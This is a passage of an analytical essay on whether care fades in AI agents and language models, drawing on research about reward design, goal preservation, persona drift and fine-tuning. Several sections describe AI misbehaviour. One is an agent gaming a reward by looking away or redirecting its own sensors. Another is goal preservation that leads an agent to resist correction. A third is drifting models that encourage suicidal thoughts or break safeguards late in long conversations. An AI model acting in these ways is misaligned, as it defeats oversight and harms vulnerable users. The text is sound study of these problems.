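Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the first experiment online with 1,177 American participants and got a different result. People felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not the instructions mentioned a donation. However, the instructions had little effect on expectations, since about 67% of those who read that they would have to state a donation expected to be asked for money, compared with 59% of the others. Even among people who said they had expected a request, the team found no sign of a compassion collapse.

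The replication did not repeat the other two experiments, although a short questionnaire on emotion regulation did not support the second. So the evidence that people suppress compassion for large groups to avoid its burdens is weak. The card-deck studies are better evidence of avoidance, but they measure a choice between mental tasks and don't show that people neglect someone they could have helped.

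### Whether compassion is what tires

Carers who are responsible for more people tend to report more compassion fatigue. Cameron and Payne mention the suggestion that carers stifle their compassion to avoid exhaustion, which would make compassion fatigue partly a form of avoidance. But workload alone could exhaust a carer, so the correlation doesn't show that avoidance is involved.

The psychologists Olga Klimecki and Tania Singer think "compassion fatigue" is the wrong name for carers' exhaustion. They attribute the exhaustion to empathic distress, which comes from taking on another's pain as one's own. They distinguish this from compassion, a warm concern that includes a wish to help, which they think can protect against the distress. In a training study they published with colleagues in 2014, participants who practised sharing others' suffering felt worse when they watched videos of people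 in distress. Training in compassion then reduced their negative feelings and increased their positive ones. The study measured reactions to videos, so it doesn't show how long compassion would last in someone who cares for patients every day.

Scheffer, Cameron and Inzlicht (2021) found in *Caring is Costly* that people often avoid feeling compassion as well, which is unexpected if compassion is pleasant. According to Neuroscience News' *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others*, participants could find compassion mentally taxing, and Cameron suggests that it may take less effort towards family than towards others. So replacing shared distress with compassion may make caring less painful without making people willing to do it.

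### Remedies and their limits

A designer can make distress persist when the agent looks away, as Byrnes's belief-triggered penalty would. If the penalty for suffering is 0.5, helping becomes the better choice once more than 36% of the distress remains after the agent looks away. The threshold is 18% for a penalty of 1 and 60% for a penalty of 0.3. With this persistence, a stronger drive does make helping more likely, but mild suffering is still the easiest to ignore. If the agent's memory of the suffering fades quickly, it can wait for the distress to pass.

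Memory also doesn't help people the agent has never checked on. Suppose one patient in five is suffering, and the agent loses 0.5 from distress if it knows a patient is suffering, or 0.2 from the effort of helping immediately. An agent that assumes unseen patients are fine has no distress before checking, so checking adds an average loss of 0.04 even if it always helps immediately. If the agent instead assumes that each unseen patient has the average distress of 0.1, checking and helping when necessary reduces its average loss from 0.1 to 0.04. Checking is then worthwhile if the effort of checking adds a loss of less than 0.06. This works only if the agent's beliefs follow the evidence, since a comforting belief would remove the reason to check.

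Basing the reward on the sufferer's actual condition removes the benefit of looking away. Helping still gains 0.30, but looking away now loses 0.02 because the suffering still counts toward the reward. This is easy in a simulation, where the program has access to everyone's condition. A robot in a hospital would depend on sensors, and if it controlled them, it could point a camera elsewhere or measure patients only at their best moments. To prevent this, a person or another system would have to do the measuring.

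A reward for other people's happiness could send the agent to people who are already happy. In *Absence and Presence of Human Interaction* (2020), researchers induced loneliness in some participants. These participants then chose to share positive emotions 53% of the time, compared with 32% for the others, but were no more willing to share negative emotions.

Rewarding the act of helping avoids that problem but can also reward an agent for letting other people suffer. In the first example, a bonus above 0.18 makes helping better than looking away. But under a homeostatic reward, an agent that lets someone come to harm and then helps loses 0.5, regains it, gives up 0.2 to help and collects the bonus. It therefore gains overall from the harm if the bonus is above 0.20. If we ignore discounting, the only safe bonuses are between 0.18 and 0.20, a range as wide as the reward lost by looking away.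 Raising that loss to 0.15 would widen the range to between 0.05 and 0.20.

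## Whether a fixed terminal objective prevents fading

Most of the weakening described so far comes from something that changes, such as a running average, a set point or a network's weights. Giving the agent a fixed terminal objective, something it pursues for its own sake, prevents changes only in whatever the designer actually holds fixed. A constant reward can still train an agent that stops caring, and an agent whose weights never change can still act differently at the hundredth encounter than at the first. An agent that plans ahead has a reason to protect its own concern for others if it can foresee the change.

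### Four things a designer can hold fixed

With a fixed reward formula, the set point can't drift towards the sufferer's usual condition. But the reward can still fade as novelty wears off, because a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ shrinks as the number of encounters $n$ grows, even though the formula stays the same. The reward for the same help stays constant only if the formula also doesn't depend on how often the agent has encountered the need before.

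Even then, the formula doesn't fix what the trained network wants. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that in a brain-like AI, reward keeps reshaping desires as long as learning continues, until they match the reward very closely, including its mistakes. If the reward penalizes signs of distress, a carer that began by wanting its patients to be comfortable may come to want them to show no distress, which heavy sedation would achieve.

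Fixed reward weights preserve the designer's trade-off between care and other goals, but the agent's other opportunities can improve. Suppose relieving someone's suffering takes an hour and is worth 10 task points. An agent that can earn 5 points an hour at its task will help. If practice later raises that to 12, it will ignore the sufferer, although neither the weights nor the suffering has changed. An agent that improved faster at its task than at helping would therefore help less and less, even without habituation.

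A planner predicts the results of each available action and scores them with a utility function over states of the world. If that function is fixed and refers to a patient's actual condition, the planner has no reason to look away, because the patient would still be just as ill. It also doesn't unlearn its concern when no reward arrives. It can still underestimate a need or face more needs than it can meet, and a concave utility function would make each additional person count for less.

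Fixing the policy means ending training, which stops drift and unlearning but also any correction of mistakes. A fixed policy can still respond to the past. For example, the fixed rule "help, unless this person has already asked three times today" produces a response that fades during the day and recovers overnight. A language model with frozen weights could behave similarly, because its input includes the conversation so far.

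### An agent's reason to keep its objective

Steve Omohundro, and later Nick Bostrom, argued that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to preserve that goal. If it stops wanting something, it will stop working towards it, which is a bad result by the standard of what it wants now. A commenter in an online discussion, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, distinguishes two ways in which an agent could score its future:

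$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big].$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V_{t_0}$ is the agent's objective when it makes the decision, and $V_t$ is its objective at time $t$. Suppose a carer expects its patient to be comfortable on 90 of the next 100 days if it keeps caring, and on 20 if it lets itself become indifferent. By its present objective, indifference means 70 fewer good days, so it tries to keep caring. An agent that scores each day by the objective it has that day would instead change its objective if it could adopt one that is always satisfied, because it would then count 100 good days instead of 90.

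Byrnes illustrates goal preservation with someone in the middle of a long disarmament campaign, who would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is because the campaign would then fail. Byrnes also avoids cigarettes so as not to start wanting them. A carer that expected long exposure to suffering to blunt its concern could take similar precautions, but the simplest would be to avoid the patients it is meant to care for. An AI might instead be able to change its own learning rates. The same motive to preserve its goal would make an agent with a badly specified care objective resist correction.

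The argument assumes that the agent cares about the future, judges it by its present objective, foresees the change and can prevent it. Foresight is the doubtful assumption here, because habituation is gradual. Suppose an agent divides its effort between care and a task, and its utility is

$$w\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{1-x},$$

where $x$ is the share of effort it spends on care and $w$ is the weight on care. With $w = 1$, it spends half its effort on care. If $w$ slips by 1%, its utility as measured by the old weight falls by only 0.00002, because a slightly different split is almost as good as the best one. An agent that considers each slip separately, using the weight it has at the time, has almost no reason to prevent any of them. After 100 slips, $w$ is 0.37 and care gets 12% of the agent's effort. By the original weight, the loss is now 0.13, so an agent that foresaw the whole series would have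 about 7,000 times as much reason to act as one that saw only the first slip.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that by abandoning a goal, an agent never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She has no cake to eat on Monday, abandons the goal that night, and turns down a slice on Tuesday, when she no longer has the goal. In the online discussion, Southan stresses that they aren't predicting that AI systems will change their goals, only denying that it would be irrational.

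A critic in the same discussion replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal before she finishes. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and knows her decision will prevent one. This is true by construction for an agent that scores the future by $V_{t_0}$, since not pressing the button leads to a future that scores lower.

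The dispute matters more when nobody knows how an agent scores its future. In the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence*, Gallow finds that rational choice is biased towards preserving desires, even if those desires are random. This bias doesn't guarantee preservation, and Byrnes likewise calls preservation a strong default that other desires can override. People often welcome changes in what they want and see them as growing wiser. A carer that also wanted peace of mind might let its concern for its patients weaken.

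### Byrnes's two dilemmas

The planner's protection depends on a utility function that refers to people's actual welfare, and Byrnes doesn't know how to install anything that complicated in a brain-like AI. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) considers an agent that instead learns gut reactions from examples labelled good or bad. This leads to a dilemma about whether the agent should ever stop learning from the labels.

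Suppose a program that reads patients' faces supplies the labels. If the agent keeps learning from them, it will eventually meet cases the program gets wrong. A new drug that relaxed the face without easing the pain would earn a good label, and the agent would come to favour it. If the designer stops the updates after a year, the agent's reactions stay attached to the concepts it had then. It may later discover that many patients smile out of politeness, and a warm reaction to smiles will then no longer track comfort. So stopping the updates can produce something close to fading, in which the reaction stays as strong as ever but the situations that ought to trigger it no longer do.

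Byrnes's other dilemma is whether to lock in an agent's values. Locking in a value such as the wrongness of torture prevents moral growth, and may make the agent brittle when technology and understanding change radically. Leaving values open makes it impossible to predict what the agent will want after such changes. Many doctors once thought it kind to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient, and a carer whose values were locked in at that time would still hide it.

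Byrnes finds all of these options intuitively unacceptable but, if forced to choose, mostly prefers to keep updating and leave values open, because human societies already live this way and a capable AI could use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. The second reason is much the same as Omohundro's argument and is equally vulnerable to gradual drift. Byrnes also favours an AI that shares its insights with people instead of acting alone, so that it would start working on the problem before some of the most disruptive technologies arrived. But Byrnes concedes that thinking hard about philosophy could severely change an AI's concepts even without new technology.

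Updating can also be selective. In the 2025 essay, Byrnes proposes that people have a learned detector for other people that updates only when someone is physically present, so thoughts of absent people don't count as false alarms. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers ever worse bargains at the expense of distant aliens. By the tenth day, the offer is a small bubble tea in exchange for the destruction of an inhabited planet. Byrnes would still refuse, even though nobody would ever find out.

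The 2026 essay partly corrects this account. Byrnes now thinks pausing updates doesn't make an agent kind, and by itself leads to things like phobias and risk aversion. The aliens are protected because the agent's reward depends on believing they are happy. Selective updating might therefore keep a care drive from fading, but the designer would first have to create the drive.

A 2023 proposal by Byrnes comes closest to a drive that cannot fade. Engineers would locate the concept of human flourishing inside the AI and make it a very strong desire. They would then patch the learning algorithm so that this desire could never fade and no other could become comparably strong. Byrnes has grown more pessimistic about the plan. The plan would fix the strength of the desire, but the meaning of the concept can still change as the AI learns.

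### The case for letting a drive weaken

A desire that no other motive can rival is also dangerous. Byrnes expects that an AI with extremely strong sympathy and nothing to balance it might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips to maximize their pleasure. Extremely weak sympathy would have no effect. Byrnes reasons that some strength in between should let sympathy influence the AI without overriding its other motives, but doesn't know what that strength is.

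The psychologist Mark Muraven (2017), in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation*, proposed that agents should tire of pursuing any one goal. To concentrate on a goal, an agent has to suppress its other goals. In Muraven's design, this suppression weakens the longer it lasts, even if the agent is making good progress and nothing around it has changed. Eventually the agent switches to another goal, possibly a less important one. Muraven's human examples include people who stop working, playing video games or even taking heroin, at least for a while.

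Muraven gives no formula for goal fatigue, but a simple one illustrates how it would affect care. Suppose helping a patient is always worth 1, and a competing task is worth 0.7 plus 0.01 for every step since the agent last worked on it. After 30 steps of helping, the agent leaves for the task, although the patient's need and the value of helping have not changed. In a repeated-need test, this would look like habituation, because helping would fall and then recover after a period of other work. The experimenter could distinguish the two by removing the competing task. An agent with goal fatigue would resume helping immediately, while a habituated one would still respond weakly.

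An agent that abandoned a resuscitation because of goal fatigue would be a poor carer, but Muraven allows an important goal to hold off fatigue for a time. Muraven also wants an agent's fundamental goals to be permanent, so fatigue would interrupt the pursuit of care without removing the goal. The human evidence is weaker than the proposal suggests. Muraven relies on research reporting that self-control runs down with use, but when 23 laboratories repeated an experiment of this type in 2016, they found an effect close to zero. Goal fatigue could still be useful in engineering even if people don't work this way.

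### Language models and target ranges

Another way to prevent fixation is to give each goal an upper limit. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, written with Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, Roland Pihlakas argues that an agent has less incentive to take extreme measures when its goal has a target range, because beyond some point more of a good thing is harmful.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models respect these limits. At each of 100 steps, a model chose how much to add to a quantity that also fluctuated at random. The model earned one point per unit added. Whenever the quantity was more than 10 units from its target, the model also lost ten points for each unit of distance. The model could see all its earlier actions and their rewards. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that such a quantity could represent the state of someone else's body, such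 as a human's, which would make the task a simple form of care.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini were each run ten times. Both models mostly kept a single quantity near its target. With two independent quantities, they often did well for a while and then drove one quantity far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini was still managing both after about 40 steps, but then kept adding to the second until it was more than 200 units above its target. In another, it finished nearly 11,000 units above. At step 99 of that run it added 325 units, which earned 325 points and left it with a penalty of about 110,000.

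Diminishing returns didn't reliably prevent fixation either. In another task, the models divided up to ten units per step between two totals, and each added unit earned less as its total grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first total from the 11th step onwards. By the last step, putting them into the second would have earned nearly seven times as much, even without counting a separate penalty for imbalance. Telling the models that they needed to balance the two totals improved their performance but didn't eliminate the failures.

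Within each run, the reward formula, the relative sizes of the rewards and the network's weights stayed constant, and only the record of past steps grew. If the two quantities had been the conditions of two patients, the models would have given one a massive overdose and, in some runs, given the other too little attention. This differs from habituation because the models often acted more strongly over time and, as Pihlakas and colleagues report, usually didn't recover. They suggest that the models may have been imitating their own earlier actions or falling back on a habit of maximizing, but didn't test these explanations.

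The experiment shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are. Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified the patterns by reading the logs and gave no overall failure rates. Both models were smaller, cheaper versions from 2024. Nobody appears to have published results for current models on the same tasks.

### Care that satiates without habituating

A care drive with a fixed set point for each person can satiate without habituating. But a carer with many patients may never find them all well at once. Suppose each patient is in need a tenth of the time, independently of the others. All of them are well at once 35% of the time if there are 10 patients, but only 0.003% of the time if there are 100. With 100 patients, the drive as a whole is almost never satisfied and could keep the carer from doing anything else.

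The agent's concern for its patients doesn't have to fade for it to get other work done. With the squared drive used earlier, reducing a gap $g$ by 0.1 earns $0.2g - 0.01$. If other work always earns 0.05, the agent helps whenever someone's gap is above 0.3 and otherwise does the other work. If each of 100 patients independently has a gap above 0.3 1% of the time, the agent is free for other work 37% of the time.

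Needs below the line would go unmet as long as other work was available, so a designer might reserve a fixed part of each day for them. The line could also move from 0.3 to 0.5. If practice raised the value of the other work from 0.05 to 0.09, the agent would start ignoring gaps of up to 0.5. To keep the line at 0.3, the designer would have to cap the reward for other work as well as fix the reward for care.

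## Whether learned concern fades in language models

Most of the designs discussed so far compute a reward or a need while the agent acts. A deployed language model usually computes neither. Its considerate habits are stored in weights that no longer change, so one user's suffering cannot dull its response to the next user's. A long conversation can still weaken the model's concern while it lasts, and further training can overwrite the habits themselves. Researchers have measured both effects. Neither looks much like habituation, though there appears to be no published study in which a model was shown the same need many times.

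### How a model learns considerate behaviour

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that some representation of a frustrated customer's feelings makes it easier to predict what the customer will write next. At this stage, the model can continue a text in the voice of a nurse or a bully.

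Developers then train it to play one character, the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: fine-tuning on chosen conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against written principles. OpenAI combined the first two in 2022, with 40 contractors ranking the model's answers, according to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*. Some developers also use midtraining, an extra stage in which the model keeps predicting the next word, but in documents chosen to teach it something.

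Some of the Assistant's kindness seems to come from the people in the original training text. Lu and colleagues took the direction that marks the Assistant in a trained model's internal activity and added it to the activity of base models, which had only learned to predict text. The base models then more often completed "My job is to" with supportive and professional roles, such as therapist or consultant.

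Normalizing several rewards and failing to maintain mastered habits can also affect care in language models during reinforcement learning, but both problems end when training ends.

### What frozen weights rule out

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) write a model's reply in round $t$ of a conversation as

$$r_t = f_\theta(p, h_{t-1}, u_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reply, not a reward. $u_t$ is the user's latest message, $h_{t-1}$ is the earlier messages and replies, $p$ is any standing instruction about the character to play, and $\theta$ is the weights. In a deployed model with frozen weights, $\theta$ is the same in every conversation. The formula contains no reward, so it has no prediction error that could shrink and no value estimate that could be unlearned.

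When a new user arrives, $h$ is empty, so the probability of each reply to "my father died this morning" is the same whether the model has comforted nobody or a million people before. It therefore cannot habituate from one user to the next.

This assumes that each user has a separate conversation. An AI agent that works through a charity's inbox in one long session has all the earlier messages in $h$, so when it reaches the hundredth plea for help, its input includes the other 99. Its response could in principle habituate within the session even though its weights haven't changed. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) notes that even certain nonliving materials habituate.

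A week's pause in a conversation would not restore the response, because the transcript stays the same. The response could recover only if the user started a new conversation or enough unrelated text intervened.

### Drift away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues wanted to measure how far a model strays from its usual character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions while playing characters from a list of 275, which ranged from consultants to ghosts. They then averaged each model's internal activity when it was behaving normally and subtracted the average for the characters. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

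They then had other AI systems play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The models stayed close to the Assistant when the subject was coding or writing, but all three drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

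This serious failure of care came late in a conversation, but repetition may not have caused it. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position. A habituated response would depend on how often the need had come up. But users' later messages follow from earlier ones, so this analysis doesn't rule out some cumulative effect.

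The axis also doesn't measure concern. Lu and colleagues found that the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, although playing the demon leads to more harmful answers. In their case studies, some models reinforced a user's delusions or supported social isolation, which looks more like misplaced agreement than indifference.

Models can also drift towards their default character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told seven models to play one of eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually lost the character, especially when users gave them ordinary tasks instead of asking about the character's life. Their answers came to resemble those the same model gave without a character, and they refused harmful requests more often as the dialogues went on. The longest dialogues contained between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens,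 well within what each model could process at once, so the instruction was still part of the input.

If an operator instructs a model to be an unusually compassionate nurse, the extra compassion might therefore wear off while the default character's compassion remains. This is an inference, since none of the eight characters was a carer. Drift can begin much sooner than the hundredth round. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of LLaMA-2-70B talked to each other.

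OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a similar problem in ChatGPT, warning that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI gave no rate for such failures there. The Decoder, a news site, later reported that OpenAI put an updated GPT-5's reliability at over 95% in longer and more challenging conversations. That is reassuring about overall reliability, but it doesn't show whether the remaining failures become more common as conversations grow.

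Designers can limit this kind of drift without further training. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position $\tau$ on the Assistant Axis and corrected the model's internal activity $a$ whenever it fell below that value:

$$a \leftarrow a - v\,\min(\langle a, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

The vector $v$ is the axis, and $\langle a, v\rangle$ is the current position along it. If $v$ has length 1, the minimum is 5 and the position has dropped to 3, the formula adds $2v$ and restores the position to 5. At 5 or above, it changes nothing. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that use a role to get round the model's safeguards, without lowering scores on tests that included emotional intelligence. It also made Llama's response to the distressed user less harmful. Like a fixed set point, the minimum doesn't change with experience, but it protects the Assistant's character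 rather than concern specifically.

### Empathy over many turns

Studies that score empathy directly have found more repetition than fading. The result that looks most like habituation comes from *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), which reports that chatbots in medical conversations said they were "sorry to hear" about a patient's first complaint but did not use similar language later, when it would have mattered more. However, the later messages did not repeat the first, so the chatbots may have treated sympathy as part of a greeting.

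*EmoHarbor* (2026) tested the model Doubao-Pro with simulated users for up to 15 turns. All its scores fell slightly as conversations went on, and its replies became much more repetitive. Simulated users often left early because the support wasn't helping. The late scores therefore come disproportionately from conversations that were going well, so the real decline may be larger.

In *SENSE-7* (2025), people rated a chatbot's empathy turn by turn in 695 conversations, which averaged 10 turns. Conversations with at least one poor turn averaged 11.7 turns, compared with 9.5 for the rest. This difference could arise even if empathy didn't decline during conversations. If every turn had an independent 5% chance of being poor, a 12-turn conversation would have a 46% chance of containing at least one poor turn, and a nine-turn conversation would have a 37% chance.

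The clearest evidence of repetition comes from *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sorted supporters' tactics into ten types, such as validating feelings, asking questions and giving advice, and measured how often a tactic in one reply came back in the next. The rate was 27% for human supporters and between 50% and 56% for GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. Users were less willing to return to conversations with more repetition. Zhan and colleagues conclude that models lack the ability to vary how they offer empathy, rather than empathy itself.

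Their remedy adds a novelty reward to a reward for empathy. The novelty reward compares each reply only with the one before it, so unlike a bonus based on visit counts, it doesn't shrink over the model's lifetime. It rewards new ways of helping rather than finding new people to help. Average empathy scores rose by 25.3% across two small models, and repetition fell by 26.3% in the larger one. A model could still earn the novelty reward by alternating between two stock replies, although the empathy reward should discourage this if neither reply suits the user.

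If a model keeps offering the same sympathy, the person receiving it may habituate, rather than the model. In *MATE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025) had 29 young Korean adults work through 33 increasingly personal questions with GPT-4o. Participants often described its sympathy as indiscriminate agreement that ignored what they had told it, and these faults persisted across all three stages of the conversation. We can't tell from the interviews whether participants grew tired of its phrases or disliked them from the start. In a second study with 53 people, GPT-4o criticized and rewrote each reply before sending it. The replies became more natural, but 62.5% of the participants whose AI partner had a personality like their own now got agreement that had too little to do with what they had disclosed.

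Models still respond to changes in need during a conversation. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) split posts by people seeking support into fragments and fed them one at a time to two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Over more than 6,200 turns, they used simple classifiers to read each model's internal estimate of the user's distress. As that estimate rose from no distress to moderate or higher, the share of Llama's replies that expressed empathy rose by 24.8 percentage points, while the share that taught the user something fell from 35.8% to 8.3%. OLMo's replies changed in the same directions.

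A model can become more sympathetic and less useful at the same time. In one of Star and colleagues' examples, a 16-year-old who is about to become a father asks what to buy and where to find parenting courses. The model offers general advice and tells him he will be an amazing dad. A test that counted only sympathetic phrases would score this reply as an improvement in care.

### Emotion representations and repeated stimuli

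If a model keeps using the same phrase, its replies alone can't show whether its internal response has weakened. Sofroniew and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then averaged its internal activity over the stories to get a vector for each emotion. The vectors track meaning as well as wording. When only the dose changed in a user's sentence about taking a painkiller, the vectors' activity changed with it.

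The vectors also affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities and rated each activity based on Claude's choices. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. The "loving" vector was active for all 12 test messages, which ranged from a child's first steps to a dog's death. This fits the model's tendency to reply with empathy.

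Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that the model's activity carries a lasting mood from one word to the next. The vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and the model can use earlier text when needed. There seems to be no store of sympathy that repeated use could deplete. An internal response could still weaken if the earlier text contains many similar messages.

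The closest experiment to a repeated-stimulus test measured models' own apparent distress. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (*Gemma Needs Help*, 2026) gave models impossible number puzzles and told them seven times, in neutral language, that their answer was wrong. On a scale from 0 to 10, the frustration in Gemma 3 27B's replies rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations showed strong negative emotion, compared with less than 1% for each model outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

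Repetition therefore strengthened Gemma's response. Psychologists call this sensitization, the opposite of habituation. The other models' low scores are weak evidence about habituation, because a response that starts near zero can hardly fall. More importantly, the experiment measured frustration at the model's own failures, not concern for somebody else. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, 2024) found that repeating a question did not affect a model's performance, but answering correctly is not a response to need either.

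A proper test could use the charity's inbox. The agent would read equally urgent requests from different people at positions 1, 10 and 100, with similar requests in between. In a second session of the same length, routine paperwork would replace the requests in between. If the hundredth request got a weaker response only in the first session, the cause would be repetition rather than session length. The other stages of the repeated-need test would stay the same, with unrelated work as the rest period and the emotion vectors as the internal signal. The senders need to differ because a shorter tenth reply might be reasonable if one person had sent the same message ten times.

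### Memory between sessions

Some chatbots store notes about a user and add them to the input of later conversations. In the formula, a new conversation then starts with a history, so any effect one session had on the model's concern could carry over to the next. Suppose a chatbot saves the note "often says he feels hopeless; already has the hotline number". The next time the user writes that he feels hopeless, the model may treat the message as routine.

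A decline of this kind would affect only one user and would last until someone deleted the note, whereas habituation fades with time. This is conjecture, because nobody appears to have measured how stored notes affect a model's response to repeated distress. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) does report that ChatGPT's ability to refer to earlier conversations makes consistent safety measures harder to maintain.

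Memory can also make a model more attentive. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that a message may seem harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern within or across conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to help ChatGPT recognize risk that emerges over time. A saved note that a user has felt hopeless for six weeks should then raise concern. Whether memory weakens or strengthens the response probably depends on what the program saves and how developers have trained the model to use it.

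### Compassion for animals after further training

Changes to the weights can have larger and more lasting effects. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to be more compassionate towards animals and then trained it on something else. They used about 3,000 artificial documents, such as institutional reports, that linked concern for animals with good results and with being a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. The documents never told the model that it should care. For comparison, they trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

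Brazilek and Tidmarsh's evaluation, Animal Norms In Moral Assessment (ANIMA), has 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and urban planning. Another model judges each answer on whichever of 13 points apply, including whether it offers less harmful alternatives and whether it gives severe harm more weight than minor harm. Refusing to discuss the subject earns a poor score. They ran the evaluation 30 times, both before and after ordinary fine-tuning unrelated to animals.

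| Unrelated training examples | Model trained on documents | Model trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents worked far better at first, but training on 2,500 unrelated examples removed most of their advantage, and the remaining gap after 5,000 was not statistically significant. Both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples. General training can raise ANIMA scores without adding compassionate content, perhaps because the model gets better at answering questions. In another experiment, ordinary fine-tuning raised a base model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%. The final scores therefore don't measure only the compassion that survived training.

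The first row also does not show that documents teach compassion better than questions and answers, because the model trained on documents learned from 5.12 million words and word fragments about compassion, and the model trained on questions and answers learned from 0.19 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used one small model and have not checked the automatic judge against human experts.

Some of the effect lasted. Training on the animal documents also made the model more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned. This advantage over a model trained on documents about urban density was still significant after ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate comparison, ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion for animals, but reinforcement learning with automated feedback did not. So the kind of later training may matter as well as the amount.

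Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that other researchers taught models that AI systems are well behaved and found that the effects survived later fine-tuning. They suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, because those researchers started from base models, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from models already trained as assistants. This can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also started from a base model, and fine-tuning still reduced that model's compassion.

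### Why this loss is overwriting

Habituation requires exposure to the stimulus. The model that lost its compassion for animals was being trained to follow ordinary instructions, not on text about one suffering animal after another. This training changed weights that its compassion also depended on.

A standard approximation shows how this happens. Let $L_{\text{care}}$ measure the model's error on examples of compassionate behaviour and $L_{\text{new}}$ its error on the new task. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the new task changes the error on care by about

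$$\Delta L_{\text{care}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{care}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

Each gradient, written $\nabla L$, is the direction of weight change that raises that error fastest. If the two gradients oppose each other, their product is negative and learning the new task makes the model less compassionate. If they are perpendicular, the product is zero and the new task leaves care intact. If they agree, the new task improves care, which may be why the model trained on questions and answers gained from unrelated training. The formula has no term for how often the model has encountered suffering.

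Rest would not undo such a change, as with other lasting drift. The likely remedy is practice during the later training, as for mastered mathematics problems. More exposure to the subject would then help, whereas in habituation exposure weakens the response.

Developers can also deliberately change a model's emotional habits with a small amount of training. Soligo and colleagues found that the base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress, and that later training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Training Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers then cut its highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3% and reduced its internal signs of negative emotion. Gemma did no worse on a test of emotional understanding, but the researchers did not test whether it remained as concerned about a user's distress. Developers who want a calmer model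 should probably check both.

### Learning after deployment

If a deployed model kept updating its weights, one user's conversations could change its responses to everyone else. If the updates used rewards, the reward problems described earlier would also return. A model that learned from user ratings might receive lower ratings for sympathy as people tired of the same phrases. It could then learn to stop expressing sympathy instead of varying the phrases.

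Overwriting would also become continuous. Suppose a model's concern starts at 100%, each ordinary conversation removes 0.1% of what is left, and each conversation with someone in distress restores 5% of what is missing. If 1% of conversations involve distress, concern settles at about 34%. If 10% do, it settles at about 85%. These rates are invented, but the example shows how to tell overwriting from habituation. Overwriting leaves concern weakest where suffering is rare, whereas habituation leaves it weakest where suffering is common.

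A developer could give each user a separate set of small weight changes, so that one person's conversations didn't affect other users. Any fading would be limited to that user, as with stored notes, but it would be harder to find and remove. It would be safer to keep the weights behind considerate behaviour fixed and train only the rest, if the two sets could be separated, but the animal experiment suggests that they often can't be.

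### Whether a caring character cares

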